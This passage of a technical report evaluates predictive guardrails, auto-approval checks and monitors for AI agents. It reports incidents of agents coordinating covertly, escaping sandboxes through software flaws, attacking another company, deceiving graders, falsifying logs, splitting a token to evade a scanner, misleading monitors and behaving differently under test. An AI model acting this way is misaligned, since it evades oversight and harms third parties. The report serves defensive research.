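Often nobody can supply the fact in time. For these cases, an abstention rule lists the facts a decision depends on and holds the action until all of them are known. For the log folder, the rule could require knowing whether another copy exists and who can restore it. The evidence for such a rule is indirect. In the study of policy-invisible violations, models without the deciding fact nearly always broke the policy, which shows the need for a rule but not how well one works. A developer would also have to measure how often the rule interrupts harmless tasks.

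### Reactions of other people and systems

Suppose the disk-space agent copies the logs to a second disk and tells the storage team. A colleague concludes that the old backup is no longer needed and erases it. A week later the second disk fails. The forecast for the copy command was correct, and a sandbox trial would have confirmed it, but neither covered the colleague's decision to erase the backup.

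Another agent can also change what happens next. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on another company's system but reasoned that it shouldn't, and paused. A second agent then posted a message giving the go-ahead and a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. A forecast made during the pause could reasonably have predicted that it would stop.

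Limited permissions are the best remedy here because they don't depend on predicting how anyone will react. If the agent's account can't reach the other company's system, a persuasive message makes no difference. The safety gains from SafeMCP, which withholds risky tools, support this approach. However, SafeMCP also blocks actions directly.

Permissions fail if the software that enforces them has a flaw. In the same incident, agents without direct internet access reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a service for installing software. OpenAI's technical report on the incident recommends several independent limits, so that one flaw isn't enough to bypass them all. This is standard security practice, but the report doesn't measure how much each limit contributes.

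### Situations unlike the training data

A predictor can also have all the relevant facts but misjudge them because its training data contained nothing similar. DreamGuard, for example, raised more false alarms on benchmarks it hadn't been trained on. Long forecasts make this worse, because recall often falls after the first predicted action.

The agent's behaviour can also become unfamiliar. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool. In the Hugging Face incident, agents with separate tasks instead built a message board inside the service for installing software. OpenAI concludes that this took them outside the conditions they usually met in training.

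An abstention rule can help here if it detects that a case is unfamiliar. One method is to compare the current state with the states in the training data and refer the action to a person if none are similar. But an unfamiliar plan can consist of familiar steps. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents could post messages with the same minimal permissions they needed to install software. A rule that measures only how unusual each request looks could miss such a plan.

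A simpler warning sign is a task that an agent can't finish. The incident happened during tests with ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning were also more likely to take part.

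These figures support giving agents a safe way to abandon a task, and perhaps limiting how long they can keep trying. OpenAI is training its models to ask for clarification or stop when a task appears broken, but has not published results showing that this prevents similar incidents.

### When the agent and the predictor make the same mistake

Some guardrails use the same language model to choose actions and to predict their outcomes. If the model misses something when choosing an action, it may miss it again when predicting the outcome.

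Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and the guardrail had a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% in general tests. If those rates hold, it lets through two harmful actions and 931 safe ones, so an action that passes has about a 0.2% chance of being harmful. But if the predictor shares many of the agent's blind spots and the guardrail catches only eight of the 20, that chance is about 1.3%, roughly six times as high. A developer who correctly calculated the risk from the general test results would still underestimate it.

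Models from different developers also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined answers from 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another, along with 20 models that rated résumés. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Such agreement was higher between models with the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size, and between more accurate models. Choosing a predictor from another developer should therefore reduce shared errors, but choosing a very accurate one may offset some of that reduction.

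*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger correlations for predicted probabilities. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions about events. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

That measure overstates how many avoidable mistakes the models share. It defines an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. If two models answered 50% to every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1, even if the events were coin tosses that nobody could have predicted better. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. The result is a good reason to test for shared errors, but it doesn't give a rate that a guardrail developer can use.

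Using a different model as the predictor doesn't guarantee an improvement. When Zhao and colleagues kept Qwen as the agent, enforcement raised its safety score less with predictors from other developers than with Qwen's own predictions. Some of the difference may be noise, and the models also differ in skill, so this doesn't show that using the same model as agent and predictor is better.

Asking a model separately whether an action would harm real people may help, even without changing the model. In the experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues, six of the seven models frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. A separate check could have used those answers. But every model also gave some invalid reasons for believing the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 did so most often. For example, it took a file of instructions for an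 AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants.

Several reviewers can also discuss a case before scoring it. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) tested this with 25 recordings of agents that had sabotaged their work. Eighteen language-model reviewers rated each recording separately, then discussed it in groups of three. The groups' agreed scores were more accurate than the average of the individual scores. Because every recording contained sabotage, a group could improve its accuracy just by becoming more suspicious, and the comparison doesn't show whether discussion would also produce more false alarms.

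### Checking for overconfidence

Recall and false positive rates don't show whether predicted probabilities are realistic, so a developer should also compare the scores with outcomes, separately for new tasks and for actions the agent proposed by mistake. Otherwise thousands of easy cases can hide overconfidence in the few that matter. When a category has too few cases to check, its scores shouldn't be the only basis for allowing an irreversible action.

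### Text that misleads the guardrail

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it has to judge as text, and it can't always tell them apart. A guardrail may therefore treat text on a web page as instructions rather than evidence, which can change its verdict. If the agent reads the same page, the same misleading text can affect both.

AgentDojo gives some idea of how well guardrails handle planted text. DreamGuard missed about a quarter of the benchmark's unsafe runs and SafePred about two-thirds. But the planted text targets the agent, so these rates measure how often a guardrail fails to catch a manipulated agent, not how often someone could manipulate the guardrail itself, which could be higher.

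Misleading text can also come from the agent. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, a monitor that Anthropic uses to review recorded runs would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in the company's July incident, because the model excused its actions in its written reasoning. METR had a similar problem when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the Hugging Face incident, because the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's change to another company's code was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reviewer judged that the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the change.

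An agent's reasoning can still be useful evidence. Many agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote that they were cheating or acting outside their task, and OpenAI reports that its monitors were very effective at flagging this in later tests. A guardrail can therefore treat such admissions as warnings, but it needs to verify any claim the agent uses to justify an action. If the disk-space agent writes that a backup exists, the guardrail should look for the backup.

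The record of what an agent did may also be false. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which agents had falsified the record of some commands. All of these cases were small experiments. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its own monitors and graders ultimately used. It is safest to record actions outside the environment that the agent can change.

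Observed effects are harder to misrepresent than descriptions. This may be one reason Caper, which judges what a command did in a sandbox, let through less harm than a check that read only the conversation and the command. But Caper's report still contains text that could mislead the judge. Fixed limits on permissions add a second layer of protection because they don't depend on interpreting text.

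### Agents that can tell a simulation from reality

Many guardrail tests use simulated tasks, and their results apply to real work only if the agent behaves similarly in both. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that this may not hold if a model recognises a test and acts on that knowledge, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests. Each model read transcripts from a set of 413 test runs and 333 real interactions and answered up to five questions about whether each was a test. A transcript's score was the share of answers that identified it as a test. A random test scored higher than a random real interaction 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

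Some of this ability may come from recognising writing styles. Differences between the models that wrote the transcripts accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores for real interactions, and the researchers adjusted for this only partly. They also measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether recognising one changes how the models behave.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) summarises separate evidence that behaviour does change, from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, and adding reasoning about being tested reduced it.

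*SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, found a similar pattern. In hazardous episodes, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely 24% of the time when its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and 39% of the time otherwise. Obvious hazards might cause both suspicion and caution, so this comparison doesn't prove that suspicion made the model safer. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a test, decided the testers probably wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

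Evaluation awareness can also make the measured rate of harm too high. An agent that believes its targets are simulated may do things it would avoid if it believed they were real, as Mythos 5 may have done. A developer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed margin to the measured rate. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the incident because it so often recognised the simulation that they couldn't be confident in the results.

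Testing a single command in a sandbox avoids part of this problem, because the agent has already chosen the command and can't choose a safer one for the trial run. The problem returns if the agent keeps working in the sandbox for several steps, because it may act differently there than it would on the real server.

More realistic tests are the main remedy. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared ordinary tests of GPT-5.2 with simulations of its real use. On three measures of evaluation awareness, rates in the simulations were within 2.6 times those in real use, while rates in the ordinary tests were substantially higher. Because the simulations reduce the difference but don't remove it, developers still need to compare test results with what agents do after release.

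### What a score for one agent can miss

Each score described so far applies to a single agent's action or run. The Hugging Face incident raises the question of what these scores would miss when many agents work together.

OpenAI had meant its ExploitGym agents to work separately. According to METR, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for ways to deceive the program that scored their work. METR used AI to analyse most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so some of its figures are estimates.

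The agents divided the work. Some ran experiments that could make their own tasks fail but gave the others useful information. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinator.

A forecast limited to one agent's run can miss harm that happens in another's. For example, one agent may post a password it found online, and another may use it days later. To catch this, the first agent's forecast would have to include what every reader of the post might do.

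Two decisions that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together. For example, one agent may be about to delete the original logs while another is about to delete the backup. Each agent's check finds that another copy exists and allows the deletion. Both checks are correct when they run, but no copy remains after both deletions.

Small risks add up across agents as well. If each of 700 agents has an independent 0.5% chance of causing serious harm, a limit of 1% per agent would allow them all to run, even though the chance that at least one causes serious harm is about 97%. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents were far from independent. Of the 533 already active on the message board before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in.

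The incident doesn't show that scores for individual agents would have failed, because the evaluation ran without OpenAI's production safeguards or reasoning monitors. OpenAI later applied its automatic reviewer, which examines an agent's riskier tool calls, and it flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. OpenAI also believes its current reasoning monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company ran these tests itself after studying the incident and gives no false positive rate, and METR's investigation didn't cover how well the safeguards work. Still, many individual actions were dangerous enough for a check on one agent to catch them.

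Monitoring agents as a group would cover risks that such a check can't. A shared record could reserve the last copy of each log, so that two agents can't delete both copies at once. A monitor could add up the deletions or spending of all agents and raise an alarm when agents with separate tasks start exchanging information. OpenAI is developing rules that require staff to respond to unauthorised coordination of this kind.

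Some evidence suggests that group activity among agents can provide an early warning. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff investigated a security alert and found that agents in an ExploitGym test were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. An alarm about the group would have helped only if it had led to a different decision.

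Coordination between companies is harder to detect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a monitoring gap in which each organisation can observe its own agents but not the pattern they form with other organisations' agents. It proposes that organisations share incident reports, which could prevent repeats but not the first irreversible loss. If a company's agent deletes its logs because a supplier has a copy, and the supplier's agent deletes that copy for the same reason, neither company's monitor has enough information to flag the problem. The two companies would have to agree beforehand which of them keeps the logs.

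## Running the check in daily use

The agent has to wait for the check before every action. If the wait is too long, people will switch the check off. Someone also has to notice when the check's forecasts stop matching what happens.

### How long the checks take

Lin and colleagues timed seven guardrails on the same four benchmarks. The table shows the range of times across the benchmarks and the calculated delay for a 50-action task, assuming one call per action. GuardAgent, the only one new to the comparison, turns safety requirements into checks that a program can run.

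| Guardrail | Time per call | Delay over 50 actions |
|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard | 0.016–0.034 s | 1–2 seconds |
| TRACES | 0.066–0.106 s | 3–5 seconds |
| PolicyGuard | 0.063–0.128 s | 3–6 seconds |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.13–0.45 s | 7–22 seconds |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 0.85–1.18 s | 42–59 seconds |
| GuardAgent | 5.3–7.0 s | 4–6 minutes |
| SafePred | 7.3–19.4 s | 6–16 minutes |

DreamGuard averaged 25 milliseconds per call, while SafePred averaged 10.6 seconds, about 424 times as long. SafePred is slower mainly because its language model has to write out a forecast and an explanation.

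SafePred could take even longer than the table suggests. The procedure that Chen and colleagues published runs the predictor once for each candidate action. An agent that proposes three candidates per step would wait three times as long, unless the predictions run in parallel. If SafePred rejects them all, the agent proposes new ones and waits again.

Lin and colleagues built DreamGuard. SafePred's speed depends on which language model it uses and where that model runs. A faster model would narrow the speed gap between SafePred and DreamGuard but probably wouldn't close it.

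False alarms can add more delay than the check itself. DreamGuard flagged 13.6% of safe runs on the ASB benchmark. If an administrator took five minutes to clear each of those alarms, the alarms would delay the average safe run by 41 seconds, compared with about one second for 50 calls to DreamGuard.

### Saving the slow check for the actions that need it

A staged check runs something fast on every action and simulates only some of them. If a task has *n* actions, the fast check takes *t*₁ seconds, the simulation takes *t*₂ seconds, and a share *q* of the actions needs simulating, then:

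total delay = *n* × (*t*₁ + *q* × *t*₂)

DreamGuard's fast check takes 0.025 seconds on average, and SafePred's simulation takes 10.6 seconds. At those speeds, simulating 50 actions takes nearly nine minutes. Running the fast check on all 50 and simulating only one in ten takes 50 × (0.025 + 0.1 × 10.6), or about 54 seconds. It would also reduce the number of tokens used by enforced prediction.

However, the simulation can't catch a harmful action that the fast check doesn't flag. If the fast check flags 90% of harmful actions and the simulation catches 90% of those, the combined recall is only 81%. A developer can reduce this loss by setting the fast check to flag more actions, since the simulation will clear most of the false alarms.

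The system should simulate irreversible actions regardless of their fast-check score. A lookup table based on Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility classes could identify many of them almost instantly. Suppose six of the disk-space agent's 50 actions are irreversible and the fast check is unsure about another four. Simulating all ten would take about 107 seconds. The ten would include the log deletion even if the fast check rated it routine.

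### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a staged check called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. So do edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can review through version control.
2. A language model examines most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
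3. If the answer is to block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step. The second verdict is final.
4. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, stop the agent and bring in the user.

Anthropic tested the two stages on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that were blocked.

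| Check | False positive rate | Unwanted real actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but let through more than twice as many unwanted actions. Adding it may still be worthwhile. If errors were independent, the first stage alone would have a 99% chance of wrongly blocking at least one action in a task with 50 harmless actions, compared with 18% for both stages together. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

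In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The model could make the same mistake with the disk-space agent and approve its deletion, because the administrator did ask for more space.

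Auto mode classifies actions without simulating them. Its instructions tell the model to judge an action's real-world impact, which requires some implicit prediction, but the check doesn't run the command or record a separate forecast. This helps explain why it did poorly in Wu and colleagues' tests, where the damage came from code that wasn't in the check's input.

The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. This keeps the agent from persuading the model to make a bad decision, and keeps planted text in a web page or file from reaching the model. But it also withholds useful facts. If the disk-space agent had read a note saying that auditors needed the logs, the model wouldn't receive the note.

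Anthropic has since added some facts back to the check's input. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the check now receives a list of unsaved changes before a command that could discard them, and is given a code repository's public or private status before the agent uploads to it. These additions let the check consider the current state without simulating the next one.

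### How auto mode compares with manual approval

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several individual and team plans. Anthropic supported the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed.

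The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. The experiment also doesn't give a false positive rate for either group.

Anthropic then examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A language model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap. The sample also excludes harm that the safety systems didn't flag.

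Apollo Research, an outside tester, attacked auto mode, shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic and withheld others. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks Anthropic had never received. The new version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

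Trajectory Labs tested planted instructions in a study that Anthropic commissioned. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode was only 0.09%, so the check had very few successful attacks to prevent. The same test is more informative about the equivalent check in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With GPT-5.6 Sol, that check reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of the check after the test.

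### Checking Codex at the edge of the sandbox

Codex normally works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. The agent does its real work there, whereas the sandboxes described earlier in this report hold a trial copy. If an action needs to go beyond the limits of its sandbox, Codex requests approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that can answer these requests instead of a person.

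In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. These proportions depend on the work and on how tightly the sandbox is configured.

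The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had also approved. If the users were right every time, its false positive rate was 0.9% on those requests. Its recall depended on the test:

- It refused 90.3% of synthetic actions that went beyond the user's request.
- It refused 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When the test also included destructive deletions and tampering, this fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block.
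- It refused at least one action in 96.1% of the harmful runs in a harder monitoring benchmark.

The reviewer considers the user's request, the environment, the security policy and the action's likely effect, then approves or refuses the action. It doesn't simulate outcomes either. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, switching to this reviewer doesn't give the agent any new permissions. It changes only who answers the agent's approval requests.

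The reviewer never examines an action the sandbox already allows. If the log folder were somewhere Codex could write, Codex could delete it without a review. Claude Code has a similar gap for edits inside the project folder. A staged check saves time by skipping actions, so somebody has to make sure the skipped ones are harmless or reversible.

### Monitoring a long run

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where checking one action at a time failed. During internal use, a model designed to work for long periods tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to its task. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled it while the program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. The model wrote in its reasoning that this was the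 purpose.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. It judges where a sequence of actions seems to be heading, but OpenAI doesn't say that it simulates outcomes.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before and that everything they missed was low severity, but it gives no recall or false positive rate. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, which makes the results harder to interpret.

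One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out. Rating such a miss by what happened makes the monitor look better than rating it by what the command would have done. Even after the event, a predicted outcome would help measure how serious a near miss was.

### What to record

Operators can tell whether a predictive check is still working if the log stores each predicted outcome alongside the actual one. The record below is an invented example for the disk-space agent.

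| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Delete the folder of old logs |
| Forecast | Frees 40 gigabytes; no other copy of the logs remains |
| Risk score | 0.6 likelihood of serious harm; threshold 0.2 |
| Decision | Held; an administrator found a backup and approved the deletion |
| Actual outcome | Freed 31 gigabytes; the backup is intact |

The forecast missed the backup and was off by nine gigabytes. The missing space may belong to a log that a running service still has open, which suggests that the predictor lacked information about running programs. The record should include the versions of the agent, predictor and policy so that a developer can tell which of them changed before the errors began.

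Forecasts are much easier to compare with outcomes if they include details that a program can check, such as which files the action will delete. A forecast that the action "may affect operations" is too vague to check.

The products described above produce verdicts without separate forecasts, so their logs can't be used for this comparison. Trębacz and colleagues instead track how often actions need review, how often the reviewer approves or refuses them, how much delay the reviewer adds, how often users override it, and which commands it flags most. These figures can show that something has changed, but not whether the check's predictions were correct.

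### Detecting drift

Drift is a gradual change in the agent, its tasks or its environment away from the conditions in which the check was tested. Suppose 4% of forecasts were wrong during testing and the check now makes 500 comparable forecasts a week, so about 20 should be wrong. If the errors are independent, chance alone would rarely produce more than 33, which is three standard deviations above the average, so a week with 40 errors deserves investigation. Counting errors separately for each tool would show whether they all come from, say, a new version of the backup software.

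If the forecasts stay accurate but the risk scores rise, the agent may be proposing riskier actions or doing a different kind of work. If forecast accuracy and risk scores both stay the same but administrators start overriding more decisions, the written policy may no longer match what the organisation wants. These problems need different fixes, and changing the threshold would not solve any of them.

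The comparison has two gaps. Blocked actions have no real outcome, so the log mostly contains actions that the check scored as safe. A developer can partly fill this gap by running a sample of blocked actions in a copy of the environment. Harm can also appear late. Deleting a log, for example, may seem harmless until an audit six months later, so someone has to be able to add late outcomes to old records.

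### When to recalibrate

A developer should recalibrate after changing the agent's model, tools or usual tasks, because DreamGuard raised more false alarms on unfamiliar benchmarks. Lin and colleagues don't test how much recalibrating would help.

Drift is also a reason to consider recalibrating, but only once its cause is known. If the agent has started proposing more dangerous actions, raising the threshold to restore the old alarm rate would hide the problem.

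Recalibrating the threshold using only runs that finished without an interruption makes it too low, because this leaves out the safe runs with the highest scores. A developer who aims to flag 5% of safe runs would flag about 9.8% after one such recalibration and about 14.3% after a second. The developer can avoid this by including interrupted runs that a reviewer judged safe, and by letting them finish so that their later scores count too.

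It is safer to test a new threshold before enforcing it. For a week, the check can calculate decisions with both thresholds but enforce only those from the old one. The developer can then review every action for which the two decisions differ.

### What official guidance asks for

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) provides the most detailed official guidance on agents among these sources. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to assess how reversible an agent's actions are, restrict its access to tools and data, and log what it does. It recommends access controls that make an action impossible over prompts that tell the agent not to take it.

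The framework also asks organisations to require human approval at important points, including before irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. Each approval request should be short and include information such as the action's risk or a confidence score. Organisations should check that approval still works, for example by monitoring how quickly people respond and how often they override the agent.

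One of the framework's case studies resembles a staged check. Dayos, a software company, sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a solution and an engineer must approve it. The agent isn't allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos sorts the requests by type, before the agent proposes anything.

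An organisation could follow these recommendations without simulating actions before they run, by using fixed permissions, a simple classifier and human approval. A predictive guardrail would also fit the framework, whose definition of guardrails covers checks before, during or after an action, and it could supply the risk score for an approval request.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on the security of AI agents by 9 March 2026, partly to inform future technical guidelines (Federal Register, 2026). The request doesn't require anyone to adopt simulation or any other control. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST also planned discussions with the finance, health care and education sectors, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation.

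The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk, which wouldn't include every office agent. Article 9 requires a risk management process that includes testing and continues throughout the system's life. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand and override the system's output and stop the system. Neither article requires a forecast of each action. A company could use a predictive check as part of its risk management, but the check wouldn't replace the human oversight that Article 14 requires.
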